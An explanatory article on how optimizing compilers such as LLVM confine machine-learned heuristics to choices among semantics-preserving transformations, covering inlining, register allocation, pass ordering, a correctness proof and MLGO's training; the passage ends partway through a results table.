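# Learned compiler heuristics confined to semantics-preserving decisions

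## How an optimizing compiler makes its decisions

A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people write in languages such as C or Rust, into the instructions that a processor runs. An optimizing compiler also rewrites the program so that it runs faster or takes up less space. There are usually many correct ways to do this, some much better than others, so the compiler has to choose. For decades engineers wrote the rules for these choices by hand. In some newer compilers, a trained model makes some of these choices. The model picks an option and conventional compiler code carries it out, so the model itself never writes code. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes building such a model into LLVM, the open-source compiler framework behind the C and C++ compiler Clang.

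### One function from source to machine code

A typical optimizing compiler has three parts. A front end turns the source into an intermediate representation (IR), the form in which the compiler holds the program while it works on it. A middle section then runs a sequence of passes over the IR, each of which either collects information about the program or changes it. A back end turns the final IR into machine code for one kind of processor. Take this small piece of C:

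```c
int adjust(int x, int mode) {
    if (mode == 0) return x + 1;
    return x * x - mode;
}
int f(int a) { return adjust(a, 0); }
```

Clang's front end translates both functions almost literally. The body of `adjust` becomes a few basic blocks connected by branches. A basic block is a run of instructions that execution enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. The sum `x + 1` becomes an `add` instruction with the flag `nsw`, short for "no signed wrap". *How Clang Compiles a Function* explains that the flag preserves the fact that C++, like C, does not define what happens when a signed sum grows too large for its type.

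The compiler then runs its passes. When the inliner reaches the call inside `f`, the compiler has its first real choice, which is whether to keep the call or replace it with a copy of the body of `adjust`. If it copies the body, the next passes replace `mode` with 0, find that the test `0 == 0` is always true, and delete the now unreachable line with the multiplication, leaving only `return a + 1` in `f`. *Automating the Construction of Compiler Heuristics Using Machine Learning* (Stephenson, 2006) takes a longer function through the same steps, which reduce a `switch` statement full of sines and cosines to a single call.

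The order of the passes was also a choice. If the compiler had looked for constants only before inlining, it would have found nothing to simplify, because `mode` could be any number when `adjust` is considered on its own.

The back end also makes decisions, though for `f` they are trivial, because on an ordinary 64-bit PC processor the function compiles to one instruction that adds 1 and one that returns. In larger functions, the back end has more choice about which values to keep in the processor's registers and how to order the instructions. Stephenson works through a case with twelve instructions, which add a number to each of four array elements. There are 479,001,600 ways to order them, and 369,600 of these respect the rule that a value must exist before another instruction uses it. All of these legal orders compute the same sums. On a simple model processor, about one in five of them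 finishes in 12 clock cycles, which is the fastest possible, while the slowest take 20.

A change is legal if the compiler can make it at a given place without breaking the program, and profitable if it makes the program faster or smaller.

### Inlining

Copying a function into its caller removes the small overhead of the call, but the larger gain usually comes from later passes, which can tailor the copy to the surrounding code, as in `f`. Copying can also make the program larger. If fifty places call `adjust`, the program may end up with fifty copies, which take up room in the processor's instruction cache (a small, fast memory for code). The extra variables also increase the demand for registers.

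Finding the best set of calls to inline is hard even in a simplified version where inlining each call adds a fixed amount of code and gives a fixed benefit, and the program has a size limit. This is the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. It is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case without the work growing explosively as the problem gets larger. In *Formal Performance and Compile Time Guarantees for Compiler Optimization Heuristics*, Shyamsunder (2026) points out that inlining one function also changes how much code later inlining adds and how much it helps. The compiler therefore cannot judge each call separately, and thirty calls already give more than a billion combinations.

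So compilers use a heuristic, a rule for choosing among options when finding the best one takes too much computation. LLVM's hand-written inliner estimates how large the called function would be after inlining, taking constant arguments into account, so in `f` it can leave out the multiplication. It then compares the estimate with a threshold, which depends among other things on how often the program runs that call and whether the programmer marked the function `inline`. Functions with a single basic block get a bonus. Sometimes the inliner postpones the decision because it looks more promising to inline the caller into its own callers first. Trofin and colleagues note that engineers had tuned these rules for years.

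### Register allocation

A processor can work directly on values in its registers, but it has few registers, and memory is much slower. In register allocation, the compiler decides which values occupy which registers at each point in the program. When there are too many values to fit, the compiler has to spill some by adding instructions that store them in memory and load them back when the program needs them.

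```c
t = a * b;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)  s = s * i + 1;
return s + t;
```

During the loop the program must keep four values: `i`, `n`, `s` and `t`. On a machine with three registers, the compiler has to spill one of them to memory. Spilling `t` adds one store before the loop and one load after it, because the loop never uses `t`. Spilling the counter `i` adds memory accesses to every iteration. Both choices are correct, but in a long loop the difference in speed can be large.

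Textbooks treat register allocation as a graph-colouring problem. Each value is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if the program needs both values at the same time. The compiler assigns each node a colour, with one colour per register, so that no two joined nodes share a colour. If the colours run out, the compiler looks for the smallest set of nodes to remove, which means spilling their values to memory. *Complexity Classes for Online Problems with and without Predictions* (2024) lists this minimization among the NP-complete problems. The graph understates the difficulty. *RL4ReAl* (2022) stresses that it matters which values the compiler spills, as well as how many. The compiler can also split a value's live range, the stretch of code over which the value is needed, and treat the pieces separately.

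*Greedy Register Allocation in LLVM 3.0* (LLVM Project Blog, 2011) describes LLVM's greedy procedure for assigning registers. The allocator puts all live ranges in a queue, largest first, and gives each one a free register if it can. Each range also has a spill weight, which estimates how much keeping the value in memory would hurt performance, based on how densely the code uses it.

Yatsina (2018), in *LLVM Greedy Register Allocator*, describes a case in which two registers hold `x` and `z`, and the allocator must place a value `w` whose live range overlaps both. The allocator compares spill weights. If `x` or `z` has a lower weight than `w`, the allocator can evict it, taking away its register and putting it back in the queue. If it can't evict either, it tries to split the live range so that a busy stretch, such as an inner loop, gets its own register. It spills only when splitting would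 not help. This allocator produced code that was 1 to 2% smaller and up to 10% faster than code from LLVM's previous allocator.

### The order of passes

Each pass changes the program that the next one works on, so the same passes in a different order can give a different result. The two-line version is the case of `f`:

```text
inline, then propagate constants:   return a + 1
propagate constants, then inline:   the test of mode is still there
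```

LLVM handles this conflict by alternating between simplification and inlining. It simplifies the functions at the bottom of the call chain first, tries to inline them into their callers, simplifies those callers, and continues upwards (Popov, 2023, *A Whirlwind Tour of the LLVM Optimizer*). It resolves other conflicts less neatly. *How LLVM Optimizes a Function* traces a short function that checks whether an array is sorted. Near the end of the sequence of passes, one that puts loops into a standard form and others that simplify branches undo each other's work several times.

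*Compiler Phase Ordering as an Orthogonal Approach for Reducing Energy Consumption* (2018) estimates that *P* passes can be arranged into about *P*<sup>*K*</sup> sequences of up to *K* steps. LLVM has more than a hundred passes, so there are about 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of ten steps. Testing them all on one program, at a million per second, would take about three million years.

*On the Decidability of Phase Ordering Problem in Optimizing Compilation* (Touati and Barthou, 2006) proves that when sequences of passes can be any length, no algorithm can always tell whether some sequence gets a program's running time below a limit *T*. The proof rests on two assumptions. The first is that the passes can turn at least one program into infinitely many versions, as repeated loop unrolling does (unrolling copies a loop's body several times so that the loop needs fewer rounds). The second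 is that the compiler has no exact model of the machine's speed.

Their proof uses a hypothetical machine with contrived running times. Each optimized version of the program represents a candidate answer to some other computation, together with a number of steps. The version takes *T* − 1 cycles if that computation accepts the candidate within that number of steps, and *T* + 1 cycles otherwise. An algorithm that could decide whether any version takes fewer than *T* cycles could therefore decide whether an arbitrary computation ever accepts anything, which is undecidable.

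This matters less for practical compilers than it may seem, because they can cap the length of the sequence and then, in principle, try everything. In practice, 10<sup>20</sup> possibilities are too many to try. LLVM and GCC, the other major open-source compiler, therefore ship with fixed orders that their developers tuned through extensive benchmarking, although *Evaluating the Effect of the Order of Optimization Passes in Quantum Circuit Optimization* (2026) notes that no fixed order is best for every program.

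### What the compiler has to preserve

All of these choices are harmless only if the transformations behind them keep the program's meaning. The natural way to put this would be that the optimized program always gives the same output as the original. Compilers promise something weaker, called refinement: on every input, the optimized program may show only behaviours that the language allows for the source program. If *B*(*p*, *x*) is the set of behaviours that the rules allow for program *p* on input *x*, then

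*B*(optimized, *x*) ⊆ *B*(source, *x*) for every *x*.

A transformation that meets this condition is semantics-preserving. Where the language allows exactly one behaviour, the condition does demand the same output. The difference shows up with undefined behaviour, meaning program actions for which the language sets no requirement at all. There the set on the right contains everything, and the compiler may assume that the case never arises. Add one more function to the example:

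```c
int g(int a) { return adjust(a, 0) > a; }
```

After inlining, `g` tests whether `a + 1 > a`. This is true unless `a` is the largest possible `int`, in which case the sum overflows. Signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler may ignore that case and make `g` always return 1. If the inliner keeps the call, the program will usually do the addition when it runs. On common processors the overflowing sum wraps around to a large negative number, and `g` returns 0. C permits both results, so the compiler has made no mistake, even though its inlining decision changed what the program prints. The error is in the source program, which let the sum overflow.

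A compiler may narrow the set of behaviours that the source allows, but it may not add to that set. LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour gives the example of a function that divides 3 by `v` if a condition holds and returns 0 otherwise. Moving the division before the test would be a miscompilation, because when the condition is false and `v` is zero, the original returns 0 but the new version divides by zero, which is undefined.

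A chain of refinements is also a refinement, because if each step only keeps or narrows the set of allowed behaviours, so does the whole chain. In LLVM, the compiler should therefore be free to choose any sequence of passes without making the program unsafe, however badly the sequence performs, provided every pass is correct.

### Learning the choices by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a model through repeated attempts instead of worked examples. At each step, the model receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. It also receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. The policy is the rule for choosing an action from a state, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward over the whole run. For inlining, the state could be a map of which functions call which, plus the call being considered. The action is to inline or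 not, and the reward is the number of bytes saved.

An alternative is supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. People can produce these labels for some compiler decisions. Stephenson measured more than 2,500 loops at every available degree of unrolling and labeled each loop with the fastest one. The resulting model beat a widely used hand-written heuristic by 9% on average on a set of scientific programs. Labeling is harder for inlining, because whether one call is worth inlining depends on what happens to the others. Trofin and colleagues say that nobody has examples of the best strategy. But a compiler can easily try a strategy, measure the finished program and try again.

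A poor attempt during training then wastes some time and produces a bloated program, but it should not produce a wrong one. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in compilers, likewise argues that in everyday use, a model that can only choose from valid actions defined by people is guaranteed to produce a valid result. This argument does not address how the compiler establishes that an action is valid, or whether the conventional code that performs it is correct. It also does not cover performance, although Shyamsunder observes that users treat very slow code as a compiler bug too.

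## Separating correctness from policy

If a model may only choose among valid actions, another part of the compiler must decide which actions are valid. Stephenson built his thesis on this division. He observed that compiler writers tend to build heuristics in two parts. One part finds the solutions that produce legal code, and the other, which he calls the policy, picks one of them. Machine learning replaces only the policy, so, he writes, "any policy that a machine learning algorithm constructs will generate correct code".

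Drawing the line there is practical. Engineers usually know exactly which rules make a transformation legal, and where they don't, they can have the compiler assume the worst. For example, if it can't tell whether two instructions use the same memory location, it can keep them in their original order and lose only some speed. Nobody has an equally clear account of what makes code fast on a modern processor, so the policy is hard for people to write well, but a bad one does not make the code wrong. The policy can also be very small. In one experiment, Stephenson used machine learning to change a single function in a 750,000-line compiler, and the test programs ran about 1.2 times as fast.

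*Credible Compilation* (Rinard, 1999) already treated legality as a separate step, describing a typical optimization as an analysis that determines whether a change is legal, followed by a step that makes the change. Stephenson added that correctness does not depend on who or what writes the policy, and MLGO later adopted the same distinction between correctness and policy. A learned policy used this way is a confined policy, meaning it affects the output only by choosing among transformations that other code checks and performs.

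### Scheduling twelve instructions

The twelve instructions that Stephenson put in different orders show how the two parts work together. They come from four lines of C:

```c
a[0] = a[0] + c;
a[1] = a[1] + c;
a[2] = a[2] + c;
a[3] = a[3] + c;
```

Each line becomes a load, an addition and a store, and each of these instructions needs the one before it. That makes four chains of three instructions. Within each chain, only one of the 3! = 6 possible orders is legal, so the 12! possible orders shrink to

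12! / (3!)<sup>4</sup> = 479,001,600 / 1,296 = 369,600.

A randomly shuffled list of the twelve instructions therefore has a 1 in 1,296 chance of being legal. List scheduling, a standard method, produces only legal orders. The scheduler keeps a list of ready instructions, which are those that depend on nothing still waiting. At the start, these are the four loads. In each round, the scheduler gives every ready instruction a priority, places the one with the highest priority next in the order, and adds any newly ready instructions to the list. After twelve rounds it has a complete order, which is legal whatever the priorities were. Stephenson points out that even random picks from the ready list produce a legal schedule.

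The priorities do affect speed. On the simple processor in the example, an instruction has to wait until two cycles after the start of the one it depends on. A common rule favours the instruction with the longest chain of work still depending on it. This rule places all four loads first, then the additions, then the stores, and the processor never has to wait. The program finishes in 12 cycles. A policy that completes each line before starting the next leaves the processor idle twice per line, so each line takes five cycles and the program takes 20. The four lines can go in 4! = 24 orders, which accounts for all the schedules in the bottom row of this table:

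| Cycles | Legal orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 75,488 | 20.4% |
| 13 | 125,096 | 33.8% |
| 14 | 100,504 | 27.2% |
| 15 | 48,608 | 13.2% |
| 16 | 16,360 | 4.4% |
| 17 | 2,720 | 0.7% |
| 18 | 800 | 0.2% |
| 19 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 24 | less than 0.01% |

Stephenson's table gives the total as 379,600, a misprint, since its rows add up to 369,600. This code takes two thirds longer under the worst possible policy than under the best.

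To learn such a policy, a compiler writer can search for a formula that turns measurements of each option into a priority. *Meta Optimization*, by Stephenson, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2003), did this for other optimizations, including register allocation. Their system started with 399 random formulas and the compiler's existing rule. It compiled and timed benchmark programs with these formulas, then recombined the more successful ones over 50 generations. The researchers restricted learning to priority functions partly because "the underlying algorithm ensures optimization legality". For one optimization, which merges separate branches into a single block of conditional instructions, the best general formula sped up programs outside the training set by 9% on average.

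### Cobalt's choose function

At the same conference, Lerner, Millstein and Chambers (2003), in *Automatically Proving the Correctness of Compiler Optimizations*, presented Cobalt, a language for writing optimizations in a form that an automatic theorem prover can check. An optimization in Cobalt has two separate pieces. A transformation pattern specifies which changes are legal, and a function called `choose` selects the ones to perform. Here is the pattern for replacing a variable with a known constant, with explanations on the right:

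```text
stmt(Y := C)         a statement sets Y to the constant C
followed by
¬mayDef(Y)           no later statement can change Y
until
X := Y  ⇒  X := C    the copy of Y can become the constant
```

The compiler finds every place where the pattern applies and collects the possible changes in a set, ∆. It passes ∆ and the procedure to `choose`, which returns the changes it selects as worthwhile. `choose` can be arbitrarily complicated and written in any programming language.

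For constants, `choose` returns everything, because every legal replacement is also profitable. Other optimizations need more judgement. Suppose a program computes `a + b` in one branch of an `if` and again after the two branches meet. If the compiler copies the computation into the other branch, the later computation becomes redundant on every path, so the compiler can delete it. The rule for when such a copy is legal is short. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which of the many legal copies are profitable, and Lerner and colleagues leave all of that to `choose`.

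The compiler doesn't take the answer from `choose` on trust. It performs only the changes in

choose(∆, procedure) ∩ ∆,

so it drops any change that was not in the legal set to begin with. The soundness proof covers every subset of ∆, and whatever remains after the intersection is such a subset. Lerner and colleagues can therefore ignore the profitability heuristic entirely when they prove an optimization sound. They don't discuss machine learning, but a neural network could serve as `choose` without any change to the proof.

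Stephenson's argument depends on engineers getting the legality rules right, whereas in Cobalt a prover checks them. The prover took an average of 28 seconds to check each of a dozen optimizations and analyses. A failed proof also exposed a bug in an early version of one optimization. That version reused a value already loaded through a pointer `X` if the program had not written to memory through a pointer since. But an ordinary assignment to `Y` can also change that value if `X` points to `Y`. The researchers thought this bug could have gone unnoticed for a long time, because few programs contain that case.

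Cobalt could only replace one statement with another inside a single procedure, so it could not express inlining. Its proofs also covered only runs in which the original program finishes and returns a value, which excludes servers meant to run forever. Course notes from the University of Washington list a later system, PEC (2009), that extended the approach to changes involving several statements, including loop optimizations.

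### The guarantee and its proof

A single statement captures what both designs aim for. Let *P* be a program, *p* a policy, and compile(*P*, *p*) the compiler's output when *p* makes the choices. Then:

for every program *P* and every policy *p*, compile(*P*, *p*) refines *P*.

In the earlier notation, this means *B*(compile(*P*, *p*), *x*) ⊆ *B*(*P*, *x*) for every input *x*. Because the statement covers every policy, engineers can prove it before training a model and don't have to prove it again after retraining.

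The proof treats compilation as a loop that starts with *q*<sub>0</sub> = *P*. In round *i*, conventional code works out *A*(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>), the set of options for the current version of the program. This is the action space. The policy picks an option *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, and conventional code carries it out to produce the next version, *q*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *T*(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>*i*</sub>). The loop ends when no options remain or when the policy picks an option that means "stop". The guarantee needs three premises:

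1. **Selection.** The policy affects the output only by picking a member of *A*(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>).
2. **Soundness.** For every version *q* that the compiler can reach and every option *a* in *A*(*q*), the result *T*(*q*, *a*) refines *q*.
3. **Termination.** The loop ends after a finite number of rounds, whatever the policy picks.

The proof is by induction. The starting version *q*<sub>0</sub> is *P* itself, and every program refines itself. Now suppose that *q*<sub>*i*</sub> refines *P*. The policy can only pick from *A*(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>), where every option is sound, so *q*<sub>*i*+1</sub> refines *q*<sub>*i*</sub>. Refinement is transitive, so *q*<sub>*i*+1</sub> also refines *P*. Every version in the sequence therefore refines *P*. Since the loop ends, the sequence has a last version, which the compiler outputs.

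The proof makes no assumption about how the policy makes its choices. The policy could be random, badly trained or adversarial, and the output would still refine *P*. The output might be slow or very large, because refinement doesn't limit running time or size.

List scheduling fits this scheme if each partial schedule is completed by adding the remaining instructions in their original order, and the whole list is treated as the current version of the program. When the policy picks a ready instruction, the scheduler moves it ahead of others that it does not depend on, which leaves the program's results unchanged. Each round leaves one fewer instruction to place, so the loop must end.

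### What fails without each premise

Suppose that a model wrote out the order of the twelve instructions itself, instead of picking from the ready list. A well-trained model might nearly always get the order right, but correctness would depend on its training. Correctness can also depend on training when a model only answers yes or no. It might answer "inline" for a call to `cos`, which the compiler may be unable to inline because the code for `cos` is in an external library. Conventional code has to catch that answer. Cobalt does so by intersecting the answer with the legal set. Another method is a mask, a list marking which options are legal at the present decision. The model must also have no other way to affect the output. If it runs inside the compiler, a memory error in its code can overwrite part of the program being compiled, even if the model picked a legal option.

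Soundness has to hold at the moment when the compiler carries out the option. Lerner and colleagues illustrate this with two identical assignments:

```text
S1: x := 5
S2: x := 5
```

Suppose S1 and S2 are consecutive statements that both set `x` to 5. The compiler can delete S1, because S2 sets `x` again, or delete S2, because `x` is already 5. If it puts both deletions in one list and the policy picks both, `x` keeps whatever value it had before, and the program is wrong. A compiler that updates its list after every change avoids this error, because once S1 is gone, S2 is no longer redundant. Cobalt performs all the chosen changes together, so its designers had to prove that changes from one pattern never interfere with each other. Cobalt's rules do not allow a single pattern to offer both deletions, so each kind has to be written as a separate optimization.

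Even if every step is sound, the compiler may never finish. Consider a function that calls itself:

```c
int count(int n) { return n == 0 ? 0 : 1 + count(n - 1); }
```

When the compiler inlines a recursive call to `count`, it inserts another copy of the body, which contains another call to `count`. Under a policy of always inlining, the compiler would repeat this until it ran out of memory. Each intermediate version would be correct, but the user would never get a finished program. A limit on the number of rounds or the size of the program prevents this. The policy also has to return a result every time. In the formulas that Stephenson and colleagues evolved, dividing by zero gives 0, so even a random formula that does this produces a priority.

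### Looking for free choices in LLVM

To apply the guarantee to an existing compiler, engineers have to know which of its decisions are matters of policy. This is hard to see in LLVM's millions of lines of code. *Revealing Compiler Heuristics through Automated Discovery and Optimization* (Seeker, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) presents Heureka, a system that looks for these decisions by forcing functions inside the compiler to return different values and checking whether the compiled programs still work. If a function's result is a matter of policy, changing it within the permitted range should not break the programs.

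Heureka wraps each function in code that can override its results, including values that the function passes back through pointers. It then uses differential testing, which means compiling a test program, running it and comparing the output with a reference. Heureka rejects a value if the compiler crashes or if the compiled program fails or prints the wrong result. Trying every integer would take too long, so Heureka starts with the largest and smallest values, a few obvious ones such as 0 and 1, and thirty random samples. If some of these fail, it uses binary search to look for a smaller range that works, either fixed or relative to the function's original result. Heureka reports a heuristic when it finds such a range and at least one value in it makes the program smaller.

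The researchers applied this to about 8,000 functions from LLVM's analysis and transformation passes, roughly 2% of those available. These functions had 150,000 outputs to test. For each of 38 benchmark programs, Heureka found an average of 271 outputs it could override to shrink the program. Overriding the best single one made the programs 7.7% smaller on average than Clang's most aggressive size setting, and 11.6% smaller in the best case. Overriding several at once, with random values from the accepted ranges, raised the best saving to 19.5%. The programs were very small, however. Those in one of the two benchmark suites averaged 3 KB, so a 7.7% saving would be a little over 200 bytes.

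Some of the discoveries were unsurprising, such as the function that estimates the cost of inlining a call. Others, such as `isNoBuiltin`, did not look like heuristics. LLVM can replace a call to a standard C library function with something more efficient, such as `puts` in place of `printf` for a fixed message, and `isNoBuiltin` indicates whether a particular call is exempt. Heureka accepted both `true` and `false` as return values for all 38 programs, and it found savings of up to 7.9%.

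Only `true` is always safe, though, because in LLVM's current source code it makes the compiler leave the call alone. (Seeker and colleagues attribute this effect to `false`, but the code does the opposite.) Forcing `false` can break a program that has, for example, its own `printf` that writes to a log file. If Heureka forces `false` there, the compiler may replace the call with `puts`, and the log entry disappears. Doerfert (2020), in *Function attributes for memory side-effects*, agrees with another LLVM developer that front ends are supposed to mark any function that shares its name with a C library function but behaves differently. So the legal set contains both values for an ordinary library call, but only `true` for a marked one. Tests can reveal the difference only if a test program contains a marked function.

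The largest saving from a single override had a worse problem, because the compiler had removed calls to `free`, which return memory that the program no longer needs. The saving came from overriding `getLibFunc`, which looks up a function's name and returns which library function it is. The compiler uses the answer to select a rewrite, so that a call to `abs`, for example, goes to the code that simplifies absolute values. A function's identity is a fact about the program, and the compiler isn't free to choose it. When Heureka forced a different identity, one benchmark shrank by 11.6% and still passed all its tests, but Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, found memory leaks.

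A leak could eventually make a program that runs for weeks run out of memory and crash, though it arguably does not violate refinement, because C allows any request for memory to fail. Seeker and colleagues classify this override as unsafe and note that the next best one for the same program saved 8.4% without leaking memory.

Differential testing can show that a value is unsafe, but it can't establish the soundness premise, which covers every program the compiler might receive. The researchers say that Heureka doesn't guarantee correctness, and they expect compiler developers to check its suggestions and add any missing safeguards. Heureka therefore finds candidates for a confined policy, but someone still has to work out which values are legal in each situation.

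### Letting a model predict legality

Researchers can also deliberately use a model to judge correctness. Tiwari, Hakimi and Baghdadi (2025), in *A Deep Learning Model for Predicting Transformation Legality*, trained a neural network to judge whether a sequence of loop transformations is legal in Tiramisu, a compiler that reorders and restructures loops. Tiramisu's exact legality check traces which statements depend on the same memory locations, and the amount of computation can grow exponentially. These checks took up about 30% of the time they spent training a reinforcement learning agent to choose transformations.

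The network receives a description of the loops and a proposed sequence of transformations, and predicts whether the result would be legal. The researchers trained it on 5.8 million examples and tested it on another 1.21 million. When it predicted "legal", it was right 92% of the time, and it recognized 90% of the legal sequences. It therefore approved roughly 50,000 of the 570,000 illegal sequences in the test. A compiler that relied on this network alone could regularly miscompile programs.

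The researchers use the network only while training the agent, when nobody depends on the compiled programs. Once the agent is in use, they expect to use the exact check to determine what is legal. In 24 hours, the agent trained with the network completed 1.18 million steps, compared with 0.64 million for one trained with the exact check. The network-trained agent's choices were about 4% worse on a standard benchmark set. A third agent, trained with random legality labels, did 38% worse.

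The errors also made the agents search less efficiently for good transformations afterwards. The agent trained with the exact check tried 708 illegal transformations across the benchmarks, the one trained with the network tried 884, and the one trained with random verdicts tried 1,263. The agent trained with the network took 1.2 times as long to find a good legal solution as the one trained with the exact check, and the agent trained with random verdicts took 2.3 times as long.

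A network that predicts legality is effectively part of the policy as long as an exact check follows. It may discard good options or waste time on illegal ones, but it can't get an illegal one into the output. If the network replaces the exact check, it becomes part of the trusted base, the code that must be right for the guarantee to hold. Tiwari and colleagues also suggest using such a network in a search that gradually adjusts transformations to improve both predicted speed and predicted legality, and they again call for an exact analysis of the final result.

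## Inlining in MLGO: a yes-or-no decision

MLGO applied this division first to inlining in LLVM and later to register allocation. When the inliner reaches a call that it could legally inline, a small neural network determines whether it does. Trofin and colleagues state their design rule as "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". They did not change the code that copies a function's body into its caller or the checks that copying is legal. LLVM's guide to the project, *Machine Learning - Guided Optimization (MLGO)*, treats obeying a programmer's "no inline" mark as a matter of correctness, so conventional code handles it. Inlining a function that makes the caller larger, because later passes will probably shrink the result, is an optimization decision that a model can make.

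The engineers began with inlining for size because size matters for phone software and is easy to measure exactly, whereas speed varies from run to run. They expected a model to improve on hand-written rules partly because it can train on tens of thousands of files, while people tune rules on a limited number of benchmarks. A network can also easily combine many program properties, whereas hand-written rules become harder to maintain with each one they take into account. Automatically tuning the thresholds in the old rules would have been simpler, but in the engineers' experience, values that suited one program often did not suit another.

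### One call, step by step

LLVM compiles a program in modules, each of which usually corresponds to one source file. The inliner passes each call in a module to a component called the inline advisor, which recommends whether to inline it. The advisor uses the hand-written rules by default, and a command-line flag switches to the learned version. In the current source code, LLVM's *MLInlineAdvisor.cpp*, the learned advisor handles a call as follows:

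1. If the program can never reach the call, the advisor leaves it alone.
2. If the programmer has forbidden inlining, or if the function is calling itself, the advisor keeps the call.
3. If earlier inlining has already made the module too large, the advisor inlines the call only if the programmer has made that mandatory.
4. Unless inlining is mandatory, conventional code checks whether it is legal and estimates its cost. If it is illegal, the advisor keeps the call.
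5. If inlining is mandatory, the advisor recommends it without running the model.
6. For any other call, the advisor fills in the model's inputs, runs the model and converts its output to a yes or a no.

The inliner then acts on the recommendation, using the same code as it does with the hand-written rules.

The model never runs on a call that this check has ruled out, whereas Cobalt let `choose` return anything and dropped the illegal changes afterwards. The advisor treats an integer output of 0 as "keep the call" and any other integer as "inline", so a damaged model that returned 7 would only make the compiler inline a call that had already passed the check. Step 2 also prevents the model from causing endless inlining of `count`, the recursive function from the previous section.

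The legality check in step 4 comes from the cost analysis that LLVM's developers wrote for the old heuristic. This analysis returns an estimate only when inlining is legal. If it wrongly approved a call, the model could not detect the mistake, so MLGO inherits any errors in the old check.

### What the model knows about a call

Ideally, the model would receive the module's whole call graph, the map of which functions call which, along with the call in question. Processing the graph at every call would take too much computation for an everyday compiler, so Trofin and colleagues reduced it to 11 numbers:

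| Subject | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Caller | basic blocks; blocks that run only under some condition; number of uses |
| Called function | the same three numbers |
| The call | height in the call graph; estimated cost; number of constant arguments |
| Whole module | number of functions; number of calls between them |

For the call `adjust(a, 0)` in the earlier example, the number of constant arguments is 1. The height is the number of layers of calls beneath the caller. The compiler calculates it once, before any inlining. According to a comment in LLVM's source code, this input was critical when engineers trained a model to imitate the old heuristic.

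These numbers leave out most of the program, but the engineers did not expect this to hurt the model much, because the old heuristic used roughly the same information.

LLVM has since added more inputs. Two indicate whether the caller or the called function is a spare copy that the compiler keeps for optimization while the real one is in another module. Others come from the old heuristic's cost analysis, which previously contributed only a single estimate. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) count 38 inputs in total. The compiler can also supply embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize each function's code. The proposal *[RFC] Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings* describes testing embeddings by training one model with them and one without, on about 50,000 modules from a Google datacenter program.

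An older model still works in a newer compiler because the compiler sets aside space for inputs the model doesn't use. Engineers can therefore add an input to the compiler before they train a model to use it.

### Measuring success by size

Trofin and colleagues formalize the states, actions and rewards of inlining as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent a series of choices. After each decision, the compiler updates the call graph and moves to the next call, with no randomness in this step. Keeping a call earns a reward of 0. If *S* is the size of a function in machine code, inlining earns

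*r* = *S*(caller before) − *S*(caller after) + *D*,

where *D* is the size of the called function if the compiler can now delete the original, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a caller takes up 100 bytes, the function it calls takes up 60, and inlining increases the caller to 140. If other code still uses the function, the reward is 100 − 140 = −40. If this call was the only use, the compiler can delete the original function, and the reward is 100 − 140 + 60 = 20. Inlining can therefore shrink a program even when it makes the caller larger.

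The compiler can't calculate this reward during inlining because it is still working on the IR and hasn't produced machine code. Later inlining may also change the same functions. But the rewards for all the steps add up to the total change in the module's size, which the engineers could measure by compiling the module with and without inlining and taking the difference in size. They therefore trained the model on this total reward, *R*.

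The drawback is that *R* is one number for a whole series of decisions and doesn't show which ones helped. Trofin and colleagues warned that training would need more data and might produce a worse model. They considered returning to separate rewards, using a second model to predict a function's machine-code size from its IR. LLVM included such an estimator, but training moved away from methods that needed it. It had been unused for a couple of years when Grossman (2025), in *[MLGO] Delete InlineSizeEstimatorAnalysis*, submitted a change to remove it.

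### Training the network

The engineers first ran LLVM with the old heuristic and recorded the inputs and the decision at each call. They then trained the network to make the same decisions, a method called behavioural cloning. Supervised learning works here because the labels only have to record what the old heuristic did, even if that was not the best choice. The resulting network made decisions much like the old heuristic's, and starting the later reinforcement learning from it instead of from a random network made that training much faster.

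For that later stage, they compared two methods. Both use IR files saved just before inlining. In each round, many machines compile samples of these files with the current policy and measure the results, and a central program adjusts the network's weights, θ.

One method is policy gradient. The network gives a probability for each action, and some randomness during training makes the compiler try different choices. After compiling *n* modules, the training program changes the weights according to

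θ ← θ + (α / *n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*R*<sub>*i*</sub> − *B*<sub>*i*</sub>) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub>).

π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network assigns to action *a* in state *s*, and the gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub> gives the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The learning rate α sets the size of the change. *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is the size saved in module *i*, and the baseline *B*<sub>*i*</sub> can be the size the old heuristic saves there. With that baseline, all of the network's choices in a module, including any bad ones, become more likely if it saves more than the heuristic and less likely if it saves less. Over many modules, choices that usually help appear more often in the successful attempts, so their probability rises.

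Reinforcement learning often uses a second network to predict the baseline from the current state, but Trofin and colleagues found that their 11 inputs contained too little information for this. For the actual training, they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which refines the same method with several additional terms.

The other method, evolution strategies, ignores the individual decisions. The training program makes *n* copies of the network and adds random noise σε<sub>*i*</sub> to the weights of each. It then measures the size *F* that each copy saves and updates the original:

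θ ← θ + (α / *n*σ) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *F*(θ + σε<sub>*i*</sub>) ε<sub>*i*</sub>.

The weights move furthest towards the changes that saved the most. This method is simpler because the compiler doesn't have to log its decisions and engineers don't have to describe the task as a series of states and actions. But it learns less from each compilation.

### Results

Trofin and colleagues trained three networks on a Google search application with more than 28,000 modules. They compared the size of the application's machine code with what LLVM's old heuristic produced at `-Oz`, Clang's most aggressive size setting:

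| | Policy gradient | Evolution strategies | Evolution strategies, deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in each hidden layer | 40, 20 | 40, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
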